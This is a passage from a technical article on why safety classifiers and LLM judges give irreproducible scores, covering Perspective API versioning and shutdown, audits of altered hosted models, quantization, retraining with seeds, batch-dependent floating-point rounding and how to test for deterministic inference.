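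To see what this does, take 100 invented prompts, of which the old version called 20 toxic. The new version agrees on 10 of them and considers the other 10 harmless. Suppose a language model's outputs score 0.6 on average for the 10 prompts that both versions call toxic, 0.3 for the 10 disputed ones and 0.1 for the remaining 80:

| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt scores | 0.45 | 0.10 |
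| New prompt scores | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Both groups' averages rise with the new prompt scores, although the outputs and their scores are the same. This happens because the disputed prompts move from the toxic group, where they were the mildest, to the non-toxic group, where they are the worst.

Pozzobon and colleagues found this pattern when they rescored the five models from the original RealToxicityPrompts paper. Rescoring only the outputs made the models look less toxic than the paper had reported. Rescoring the prompts as well raised the toxicity figures again, especially for toxic prompts. A team that keeps the old prompt scores therefore understates how toxic its model is by the new version's standard.

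Two evaluators can also get different numbers from the same version of the API. Perspective returns one score for the whole text and further scores for passages within it. RealToxicityPrompts used the score for the whole text, while HELM used the first passage score. HELM also generated 5 outputs per prompt instead of 25. The threshold is ambiguous too, because the RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic and its code doesn't.

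### The control set and the shutdown

For benchmarks that keep adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the maintainers rescore every time they add a model. If the control results change, the maintainers rescore all earlier models. If they can't rescore a model, they mark its result as outdated or remove it. (How many texts the set needs depends on how small a change it should catch.)

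This only works if someone has kept the old outputs. The rescoring study relied on teams that had published theirs and on help from UDDIA's creators. Pozzobon and colleagues advise treating a score as outdated if nobody has released the text behind it. They also ask authors to give the date of scoring, which lets readers see which results were close together in time, though it doesn't identify the version of an API that has no public version numbers.

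A control set also needs a service to run it on. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the Perspective API's last day and offers no direct help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to rerun a Perspective baseline to confirm it or find out why it doesn't match.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers should build and govern such measuring tools themselves. Their list of ten requirements begins with reproducibility, meaning a citable version and a record of the model, dataset and metric behind every evaluation. They judge that no available classifier offers both reproducibility and a clear statement of what it measures. Until one does, they advise new projects to use models with public weights and clear versions, and to disclose the settings and prompts of any LLM judge. They also ask Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation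 guidelines. In this position paper, they haven't tested any replacement against the ten requirements.

They have also published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. An evaluator can run another classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive has no scores for other texts, and its scores come from a late version of the API, so an evaluator can't use them to confirm a 2021 score that came from an earlier version.

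A replacement that agrees closely with the archive may share Perspective's serious faults. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A classifier that matched both scores would also miss the abuse in Hindi.

Anyone with their own Perspective baseline can still rescore their texts before the shutdown and score the same texts with the planned replacement. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how much of a later difference could come from the change of classifier.

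### Hosted copies of open models

The classifier an evaluator uses can change even if its weights are public. Anyone can keep a copy, but many evaluators send their texts to a company that hosts the model, and the company may compress the weights or change the software to save money.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The evaluator collects several answers to each prompt from the hosted model and several from the original weights, with random sampling switched on. The test then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If $\bar k$ is the average count, *P* the original and *Q* the hosted model, the test statistic is in essence

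$$D = \bar k(P,P) + \bar k(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar k(P,Q)$$

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at 15. Then *D* is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. For identical models, *D* would be close to zero. To find out how large *D* gets by chance, the evaluator repeatedly draws both samples from the original model and recalculates *D*.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected alterations such as compression and watermarking about three times in four. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

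In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, and 11, including all four of Perplexity's, differed from the weights Meta had released. One of Perplexity's versions was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The figures are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same companies today.

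A pass doesn't prove that the weights are unaltered. Together.ai was one of only two providers that disclosed changes of this kind, in its case compression, and its models passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of the company. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

When a guard model answers with a single word, an evaluator can detect a change with far fewer requests by reading the answer's probability directly than by sampling answers. If an update moves a prompt's score from 0.20 to 0.25, an evaluator who sees only "safe" or "unsafe" needs about 1,100 sampled answers from each version for an 80% chance of noticing.

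Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use this shortcut in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They request one token of output, average the log probabilities over repeated requests and compare the averages at different times. They average because the log probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same. Their test can detect one additional training step, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It requires a provider that returns log probabilities. Without a reference copy, it can show that the model has changed since the first query but not whether it was the right model to begin with.

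A test this sensitive will also react to changes that don't flip any verdicts. On a coding benchmark, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance *D* and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the old inputs and count how many verdicts flipped, but it doesn't by itself invalidate the baseline.

The alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes a provider might make: additional training, compression, replacement by a smaller model trained to imitate the original, and a new system prompt. A new system prompt could alter the verdicts without changing the weights.

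Providers may also send only some of the traffic to an altered copy of a model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) examines this case with a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B. If a fifth of requests go to a copy that flips 5% of verdicts, a rerun of 100 old prompts will contain one flip on average, and more than a third of reruns will contain none.

### Compressed copies

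Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory and usually runs faster. The quantized copy often keeps the original's name with a short suffix, so it's easy to assume that the original's scores still apply.

Published tests of quantized guard models are scarce. *SafeVision* (2025) reports that an image guard model performed slightly worse with 4-bit quantization. That test quantized only the model's working memory, not its weights, so it provides little evidence about how a text classifier would perform with 4-bit weights.

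There is more evidence on chat models. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the chat model Gemma 7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of a set of harmful prompts. Four quantization methods left this figure between 92.4% and 93.7%, within the variation between runs. With a fifth method, SmoothQuant, 99.8% of the outputs were invalid. If a guard model broke in the same way and the script counted unreadable outputs as safe, the measured flag rate would be nearly zero.

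The number of bits doesn't predict the damage well. SmoothQuant normally uses 8 bits, as does FP8, one of the four methods that did little harm. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) also argues against rules of thumb based on bit count and recommends testing each model on each task.

Good results on general tests don't show that a model has kept its safety behaviour either. When the models in the clinical study were reduced to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one medical exam better than the others, but its refusals of harmful medical requests fell the most. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compared 51 combinations of model and quantization method and found that models that kept their quality did not reliably keep their safety. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that instruction following, refusal and deception worsened independently of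 one another.

These results may not carry over to guard models. Small changes can build up over a chat model's long answer, while the verdict of a guard model that puts its label first depends only on which of two logits is higher. Suppose quantization raises the "unsafe" logit by 0.5 relative to the "safe" logit. The question about the frozen computer process goes from 0.20 to 0.29 and is still labeled safe, but a prompt at 0.45 goes to 0.57 and is now labeled unsafe. A small shift changes the verdict only for items near the threshold, so its effect depends on how many there are. The evaluator can measure this effect by running both copies on the old inputs and comparing the verdicts item by item.

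### Retraining with the same seed

Sometimes the old weights are gone, and only the training data, the code and the random seed remain. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial values of new weights and the order of the examples. It doesn't fix the order in which a graphics card adds numbers, which affects the rounding. A difference in the last digit of one update carries over into the next, and Alderete and colleagues trained each classifier for 1,818 updates.

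They retrained two of their classifiers with the original seeds. The one trained by updating all the weights reproduced its old log probabilities exactly on all 1,709 test prompts. They had trained the other with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Its new version gave a different verdict on 132 prompts (7.7%), but still passed their check for reruns, which allowed accuracy to differ from the original average by up to about six points.

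The exact match may have been luck, since the researchers warn that neither training method guarantees one. The software they used has a deterministic mode that makes repeated training runs identical, and at this scale it took no extra time. But it produces different weights than the default mode, so switching it on later makes future classifiers repeatable without recreating the old one.

A retrained classifier can also match the old score but behave differently on other prompts. Alderete and colleagues trained the LoRA version with 15 different seeds. On the main test, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) had a standard deviation of only 2.0 points across seeds. But on harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifiers flagged 37.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points. An evaluator who retrains a lost classifier should treat the result as a new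 classifier and record a new baseline.

### What a run record should hold

Most of these problems are much easier to trace if the evaluator saves a record with every run:

| Part | What to save | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Revision and a hash of the files | Replaced or compressed weights |
| Template and tokenizer | The full template, tokenizer options and the token numbers for a few items | A missing category or a doubled start marker |
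| Precision | Number format and any faster modes that are on | Rounding that the settings file doesn't mention |
| Software and hardware | Versions, driver and graphics card | Small shifts in many scores |
| Threshold and parser | The value, whether it is inclusive, and the version of the script | Flips with unchanged scores |
| Hosted service | Full model name from the response, and the date | A new model behind an alias |
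| Results | Raw output, score and verdict for every item | Flips that a matching total hides |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If two weight files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical.

Alderete and colleagues kept most of this for their trained classifiers. Their software saved 437 records, each with the graphics card, the driver, the software versions, the TF32 setting, a fingerprint of the installed programs and a file of predictions for every item. It read these values from the running machine because a settings file would only have shown what they had intended. Even so, the recorded card name was not always enough to identify the hardware, since one run used a card with 48 GB of memory that was reported as the standard model.

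An evaluator can't inspect the machine that runs a hosted model, so they have to save what the provider returns. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a study of air traffic control, recorded the model names from the outputs, the names of the API snapshots and the dates of the runs. If a provider keeps dated snapshots available, an evaluator can request the same one again.

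A record can't replace the weights, which Alderete and colleagues did not save. They later found that one of their robustness tests had wrapped each prompt in the template twice, so it hadn't varied what they meant to vary. They couldn't rerun the test on the same classifiers and would have had to train new ones, so they dropped the result.

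## Why identical inputs can get different scores

Even if the old record is sound and the classifier is unchanged, with a matching hash of its weights, an evaluator who sends it the same text twice can get two different scores, which would break the third premise. How much that matters depends on what causes the difference and which items it can affect.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the tokens' probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. The software divides every logit by *T* before it applies the softmax function:

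$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

The question about the frozen computer process had a logit of 1.2 for "unsafe" and 2.6 for "safe". If a judge can write only these two labels, it writes "unsafe" in 20% of runs at temperature 1, in 6% at 0.5, and less than once in a million runs at 0.1. Sampling divides the logits by the temperature, which is impossible at temperature 0, so the software takes the token with the highest logit instead. A pipeline that reads its score directly from the logits doesn't sample.

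Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness, but outputs still vary. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed random seed. On some tasks, the best and worst runs were 5 to 15 percentage points apart in accuracy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models used as judges also changed some of their verdicts at temperature 0.

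Atil and colleagues also ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own graphics cards without the optimizations that hosting companies use, and its output no longer varied. This suggests that the variation comes from how servers process requests.

### Why the order of addition matters

A computer can get different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order, which can't happen in exact arithmetic. Horace He traced the consequences for language models in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. One of his first examples is `(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20`, which gives 0 (`1e20` means a 1 followed by 20 zeros). Moving the brackets, as in `0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)`, gives 0.1.

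A computer stores a floating-point number as a limited number of digits and an exponent. The digits available for a number as large as `1e20` don't extend to tenths, so adding 0.1 to it leaves it unchanged. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change a sum. In one test, shuffling a list of eight numbers that should add up to zero produced 102 different sums.

Language models usually compute with few digits. FP32 stores 23 bits after the leading 1, FP16 stores 10, and bfloat16, which most current models use, stores only 7. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, because 0.0016 is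 less than half the gap, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again for the same reason. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

A guard model computes its logits through many layers of floating-point sums, often with thousands of terms each. Adding the terms in a different order can change the rounding, and therefore the score, even when the text and weights are the same.

### Same text, different batch

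Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which a graphics card's parallel cores finish does not fully explain why identical inputs can get different scores. It quotes a passage by Yuan and colleagues as an example of this common explanation. The order of the additions would be unpredictable if each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, but a forward pass, in which the text goes through the model's layers once, usually contains no such step. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics card gives the same result each time, down to the last bit.

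A forward pass is therefore normally run-to-run deterministic: the same program, given exactly the same batch of inputs, returns exactly the same numbers. What it usually lacks is batch invariance, which means that an input's result doesn't depend on how many or which other inputs the program processes with it. In one of He's demonstrations, a row of numbers multiplied by a matrix gives one result on its own and another as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, with differences of up to 1,669. (The example exaggerates the effect, because it adds large positive and negative numbers that nearly cancel out.)

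On a shared server, batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. The server always returns the same results for the same set of requests, but no single user controls that set, so the variation looks random to each of them.

An evaluator with a private machine can run into the same problem. If 1,000 texts are split into batches of 32, the last batch holds only 8. If the evaluator later scores those 8 texts as part of a larger file, they will be in full batches, and their scores may change.

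The change depends unpredictably on batch shape. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, processed the same texts alone and in batches, and recorded the gap between the two highest logits at each position. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed this gap at more than half of the positions, while batches of 32 changed nothing. With texts of 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes changed anything. Someone who tested only at 512 tokens would conclude that the classifier was batch-invariant.

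On an Apple computer, the same kind of operation gave identical results at every batch size tested. Rounding is unavoidable on any machine, but the dependence on batch size comes from how programmers write the software.

### Three sums inside the model

Thinking Machines Lab traces the problem to three operations in which a model adds up many numbers. A graphics card runs each operation using a small program called a kernel. Programmers write kernels to keep all the card's cores busy, and the best way to do that depends on the batch size.

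**Normalization** keeps the numbers inside the model at a similar scale. For each token, the kernel squares several thousand numbers, averages the squares and divides each number by the square root of that average. In a large batch, each core can add up all the squares for a token by itself. In a small batch there are more cores than tokens, so a fast kernel splits one token's numbers among several cores and then adds the partial sums. Using one core per token at every batch size keeps the order of addition the same. This leaves some cores idle in small batches, but those run quickly anyway.

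Most of the model's computation is matrix multiplication, in which each output number is a long sum of products. The kernel usually divides the output into tiles and assigns each tile to one core, so each sum is computed on a single core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep all the cores of a modern GPU busy. The kernel may then split each sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition. For very small batches, it may also switch to a different hardware instruction with its own internal order of addition. The fixed version uses the same tile size and instruction for all batches, and is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

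Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, so its sums run over the length of the text. Software that serves language models caches the results for earlier tokens. Suppose a kernel adds in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it processes them separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks, and the numbers are grouped differently. Writing the new tokens into the cache before adding anything keeps the grouping the same.

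Long texts can also get different scores because the kernel splits the attention sum into as many pieces as it needs to occupy the cores. It might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and two of 500 when it is busy. Fixing the size of the pieces and letting their number vary solves this. With a size of 256, the same text always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

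Many servers process the shared beginning of requests once, then cache the result and reuse it. This matters for guard models because every request begins with the same long template. The server may process the template and the first text in a run together, but process each later text separately from the cached template. Rescoring the first text later could therefore give a slightly different result.

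A server that uses different kernels for different batches may not be batch-invariant, even if each kernel has a fixed order. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that two versions of an attention kernel differing only in tile width disagreed on 31 of 32 log probabilities. In another part of a model, 18 different settings agreed exactly, and nothing in the source code distinguished the two cases. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, therefore have deterministic modes that keep a single kernel for each operation.

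### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

To see how much the batch matters, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City". Those 8 account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct versions, so at least 72 versions had "Queens" and diverged later. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

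A separate timing test used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings and 55 seconds with a first deterministic version. Improving the attention kernel reduced the deterministic time to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the default.

The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.7 to 10 times as long per token as the normal modes. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needs determinism forces the whole batch through slower kernels, reducing throughput by 56%.

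Researchers have since found cheaper methods:

- *LLM-42* generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in a fixed order and redoes any that differ.
- *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape, so that the kernels have no reason to change their order. This requires only that a text's place in the batch doesn't affect its result, which is true of most ordinary kernels.
- Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but fix the few values that determine which one the server picks. Their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the normal mode.

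These figures are mostly for servers that generate long answers for many users at once. An evaluator who scores a few thousand texts with a label-first classifier needs only about one output token per text, so even the slow deterministic mode is usually fast enough.

### Precision and hardware

Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware as well as the batch. They ran four language models at temperature 0 on two types of NVIDIA graphics card (A100 and L40S), with two or four cards and batches of 8, 16 or 32, which makes 12 setups. (The NeurIPS conference published the paper as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.) The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, on two mathematics benchmarks:

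| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models, which write long reasoning before they answer, vary most. One had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24. The abstract calls this "up to 9% variation", but the best and worst setups were further apart than one standard deviation. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. The same model varied by about one point on the 500 problems of MATH500.

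Batch size and GPU type had smaller effects than precision. Token probabilities fluctuated slightly more with smaller batches, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. Using four GPUs instead of two mostly increased the fluctuations on the L40S but often reduced them on the A100.

Bfloat16 has three fewer significand bits than FP16, so its steps should be 2³ = 8 times as large. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured a ratio of about 8, since the smallest change in the logit gap was 0.0625 in bfloat16 and 0.0078 in FP16.

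FP32 makes differences rare but takes roughly twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

Higher precision reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate them. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three types of GPU. In bfloat16, 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the test, produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51% or less, but it reached zero in only 7 of 12 tests. They found that the number of tokens at risk shrinks in proportion to the rounding error, so ten times the precision leaves about a tenth of the changes. Only a fixed order of addition removes all of them.

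Batch-invariant kernels can still produce different scores on different GPUs if the order of their floating-point additions depends on the hardware. A baseline from an A100 may not match a rerun on a newer H100, even if the evaluator scores each text individually in both runs.

### One step in a guard model's score

For a classifier that writes its label first, we can work out what a rounding difference does to the verdict. With 7 bits, bfloat16 divides the range from 16 to 32 into 128 steps of 0.125. Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" both have a logit of 20, which gives a score of 0.500. If a different order of addition raises the "unsafe" logit by one step, to 20.125, the score becomes

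$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.125}} = 0.531$$

The same step moves a score of 0.20 to 0.22 and a score of 0.95 to 0.956, and neither verdict changes. In general, a shift of size δ in the gap between the two logits can change the verdict only if the score *p* and the threshold τ satisfy

$$\left|\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right| \le \delta$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a logit shift of 0.125 can change the verdict only for scores between 0.469 and 0.531. If 1% of an evaluator's 1,000 prompts score in that range, this shift can change at most 10 verdicts. Raising the threshold to 0.8 moves the range to between 0.78 and 0.82, which puts different prompts at risk.

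The coarse steps also produce occasional exact ties. If both logits are between 16 and 32, the gap between them is always a multiple of 0.125, so a score near the middle can only be 0.469, 0.500, 0.531 and so on. When there is a tie, a trivial detail decides the label, such as whether the threshold is inclusive. A pipeline that takes the most likely token usually picks whichever label has the lower token ID in a tie.

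When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared single texts with batches of 32 in FP16, the top next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. The two highest logits had been less than 0.05 apart at all 62 of those positions, compared with only 4.3% of positions overall.

Small numerical differences are less likely to change a choice between two labels than a choice among about 100,000 tokens, where the top two are often nearly tied. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed the model's next token 15 times as often as it changed the label from a probe, a small two-way classifier that runs on the model's internal activations.

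The shift can be larger than one step, because every layer adds rounding error. In the model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in bfloat16, about half of the gaps didn't change, and 99.9% changed by no more than six steps, or 0.375. A shift of 0.375 would raise a score from 0.50 to 0.59.

Some classifiers are much less stable than that. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and changed only the shape of the batch. No labels changed in FP32, and those that changed in bfloat16 were mostly close calls, but in the most extreme case the predicted probabilities moved by 56.7 percentage points. Some of their classifiers compare how likely the whole text is under each label, so rounding errors can add up over many tokens, which may explain the extreme case. Guard models that use two logits at one position avoid that problem, but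 it is still safer to measure the shift for one's own classifier than to assume it is one step.

### Judges that reason first

A judge that reasons first chooses hundreds of tokens before its label. If a rounding difference changes any single token with probability *q*, the probability that a text of *L* tokens changes somewhere is

$$1 - (1 - q)^L$$

Cooper and colleagues use this formula to predict how often texts differ between graphics cards. Their figures for bfloat16 imply a *q* of very roughly 0.3%. At that rate, GuardReasoner's reasoning, which is about 270 tokens long, would differ in at least one place for 56% of texts. This is only a rough guide, because they studied other models and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rate.

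Atil and colleagues observed the same tendency in hosted models, whose answers became less stable as their outputs grew longer.

Most changes in wording don't change the final answer. Xin and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33, and overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. But those problems were easy for the model, and each had one correct answer. A judge's reasoning about a borderline request can reasonably support either verdict, so a change in wording may affect the verdict more often.

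A verdict can change between runs even when the score is far from 0.5, because the near-tie may be between two ways of starting a sentence, such as "The user asks" and "The request could". After one opening, the classifier might treat the text as fiction and give it a score of 0.05. After the other, it might treat the text as a real plan and give it 0.95. Rechecking only the items that scored near 0.5 would miss this case.

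### When the text is the same but the input isn't

Some differences that look like rounding come from a change in the input itself. Padding was the largest source of differences in Kasa and colleagues' study, where it changed about 10% of all labels. All of these changes were in classifiers built on GPT-2, an older language model that adds a learned set of numbers for each position in the text. Their software put the padding on the left. A text of 40 tokens padded to 64 occupies positions 24 to 63, but padded to 128 it occupies 88 to 127, so the model receives different numbers for every token. Labels changed even where the classifier had been confident. Counting positions from the first real token removed the effect.

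The date can also change the input. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts it into the system prompt, so a run that continues past midnight uses two different system prompts. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make as many as 37.6% of prompts appear to differ between graphics cards. An LLM judge built on such a model receives a slightly different input every day unless the evaluator sets a fixed date.

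In some compressed models, the other texts in a batch affect the result more directly. These models store their intermediate numbers in 8 bits, with a scale set by the largest number in the batch, so one unusual text can make the rounding coarser for all the others. Xin and colleagues point out that to prevent this, the software has to set the scale in advance or separately for each token. Fixing the order of addition doesn't help.

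## How deterministic inference is verified

Reading the source code rarely shows which of these causes affect a particular classifier, so the evaluator has to score the same texts repeatedly, changing one condition at a time, and compare the results.

### From the same batch to a different machine

It makes sense to start with the condition that is easiest to pass:

| Condition | What changes | Likely cause of a mismatch |
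|---|---|---|
| Same batch again | Nothing | Sampling is on, or the template inserts something like the date |
| Shuffled texts, other batch sizes | Each text's neighbours and their number | The engine isn't batch-invariant, or padding affects the score |
| Restart | Cached results and the choice of kernels | The program picked different kernels |
| Another GPU or software version | The arithmetic itself | A different order of addition |
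| Hosted API at other hours | The server's load | Different batches, or a different model |

For the repeated batch, the evaluator scores a few hundred saved texts and then scores them again in the same order without restarting the program. Almost any engine should return identical numbers. If the numbers differ, there is no point in testing the other conditions, because the same fault would cause mismatches in all of them too.

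Shuffling changes which texts share a batch, and changing the batch size can make the software use different kernels. Testing these changes separately helps identify why scores differ. If scores change when the evaluator shuffles the texts at a fixed batch size, the likely cause is padding or a rounding scale that the whole batch shares. If they change only with the batch size, the more likely cause is the order in which the kernels add numbers.

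The test should include a batch size of one. A text scored alone has no neighbours and needs no padding, so its score can serve as the reference for all the others. The test also needs several other batch sizes and text lengths, because Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the effect can disappear at a particular size or length.

A restart clears the cached template and lets the program choose its kernels again. Some programs time several kernels at startup and keep the fastest, so their choice can differ between starts on the same machine. The first few texts after a restart are worth checking separately, because the program scores them before it has cached the template.

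Scores often change with the GPU or software version, so in this step the evaluator mainly counts the classifications that flipped and checks that the scores moved only slightly. The step is necessary if the baseline comes from a different machine, and optional if every run will use the same one.

With a hosted API, the evaluator controls neither the batch nor the machine, so they can only repeat the requests when the load is likely to differ, such as on a weekday afternoon and in the middle of the night. Caching has to be off, because some services store answers and return them when a request is repeated. A stored answer would match even if the provider had replaced the model in the meantime.

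After each step, the evaluator compares the raw scores, the verdicts and any generated text. The evaluator compares raw scores at full precision, since 0.4996 and 0.5004 both round to 0.50 but fall on different sides of a threshold of 0.5. The evaluator compares verdicts item by item, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in a total. For a judge that reasons first, it also helps to record where two texts first differ. If the texts differ but the verdicts match, the judge may have reached the same label by different reasoning, and it may not reach that label next time.

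### Why two matching runs prove little

Many evaluators check determinism only by running the program twice, which doesn't test whether the engine is batch-invariant. Suppose someone scores a control set of 64 texts in two batches of 32, repeats the run and gets the same 64 scores to the last bit. Both runs added the same numbers in the same order, so the scores would have matched even if the engine were not batch-invariant.

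A month after a check that seemed to show the engine was deterministic, the evaluator puts the control set into a file with 10,000 new prompts. The software sorts the file by length to reduce padding, so each control text is batched with different texts and some scores change. Trusting the earlier check, the evaluator wrongly concludes that the classifier was updated and spends a week looking for the update.

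Running the original test a hundred times wouldn't have helped, because repetition under fixed conditions tests only those conditions.

Two runs a minute apart on a shared server are a weak test of determinism. They probably run under similar traffic, so they may agree more closely than a morning run and an evening run would.

### Three hundred comparisons without a mismatch

Even a well-designed test covers a limited number of texts. Suppose 300 texts all keep their verdicts after a change of batch. If the true mismatch rate is *r* and the comparisons are independent, the probability of seeing no mismatch in *n* comparisons is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

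$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 comparisons the bound is 0.99%, so the test can't rule out about 100 changed verdicts among 10,000 new prompts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 comparisons. A single mismatch among the 300 raises the bound from 0.99% to about 1.6%.

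The bound assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they may not be. If all the texts in a batch tend to change together, 300 texts in ten batches are closer to ten comparisons than to 300, and the bound for ten is 26%. Shuffling the same 300 texts ten times doesn't produce 3,000 independent comparisons, because a text with a score of 0.01 will get the same verdict every time.

The bound also applies only to texts like those in the test. Suppose 1% of prompts score close enough to the threshold for rounding to flip them. A random sample of 300 contains about three such prompts, and even if all three match, the upper bound on the flip rate for that group is 63%. With a label-first classifier, the evaluator can instead pick 300 texts that score near the threshold. If none of them flips, at most about 1% of such prompts do, or about one in 10,000 of all prompts. A judge that reasons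 first needs a random sample, because its verdicts can change at any score.

Comparing raw scores reveals a problem with far fewer texts than comparing verdicts. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's bfloat16 model, a change of batch altered about half of the logit gaps. If a classifier's scores change at that rate, comparing the scores of five texts will detect the change 97% of the time, since the probability that all five match is $0.5^5$, or 3%. The same change could easily flip none of 300 verdicts.

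### Grading old text and generating new text

Scoring a chatbot's saved answers again tests only the classifier, while generating new answers tests the chatbot as well.

The two tests can give very different results. Latif and colleagues ran both, using an LLM judge to grade a language model and three versions of it that they had retrained for safety. Their counts imply that when the judge graded the same saved text five times, its votes were split on 19 of 1,433 items. Two of the five gradings picked at random would disagree on about 0.6% of items.

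When the original model and a version retrained with a method called GRPO generated new answers at temperature 0, the difference between their unsafe rates changed sign between two runs. The retrained model's rate was 3.0 percentage points higher than the original's in the first run and 5.5 points lower in the second. Grading the second run's saved answers five times and taking the majority vote changed the difference only from −5.5 to −4.5 points, so most of the instability came from the answers and very little from the judge.

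Pairs of answers typically diverged after 390 to 522 characters, depending on the model. That is very roughly 100 tokens, about where the Richard Feynman texts split. Latif and colleagues attribute the divergence to batch-dependent rounding, which fits the pattern, but they didn't rerun the models with a fixed order of addition to confirm it.

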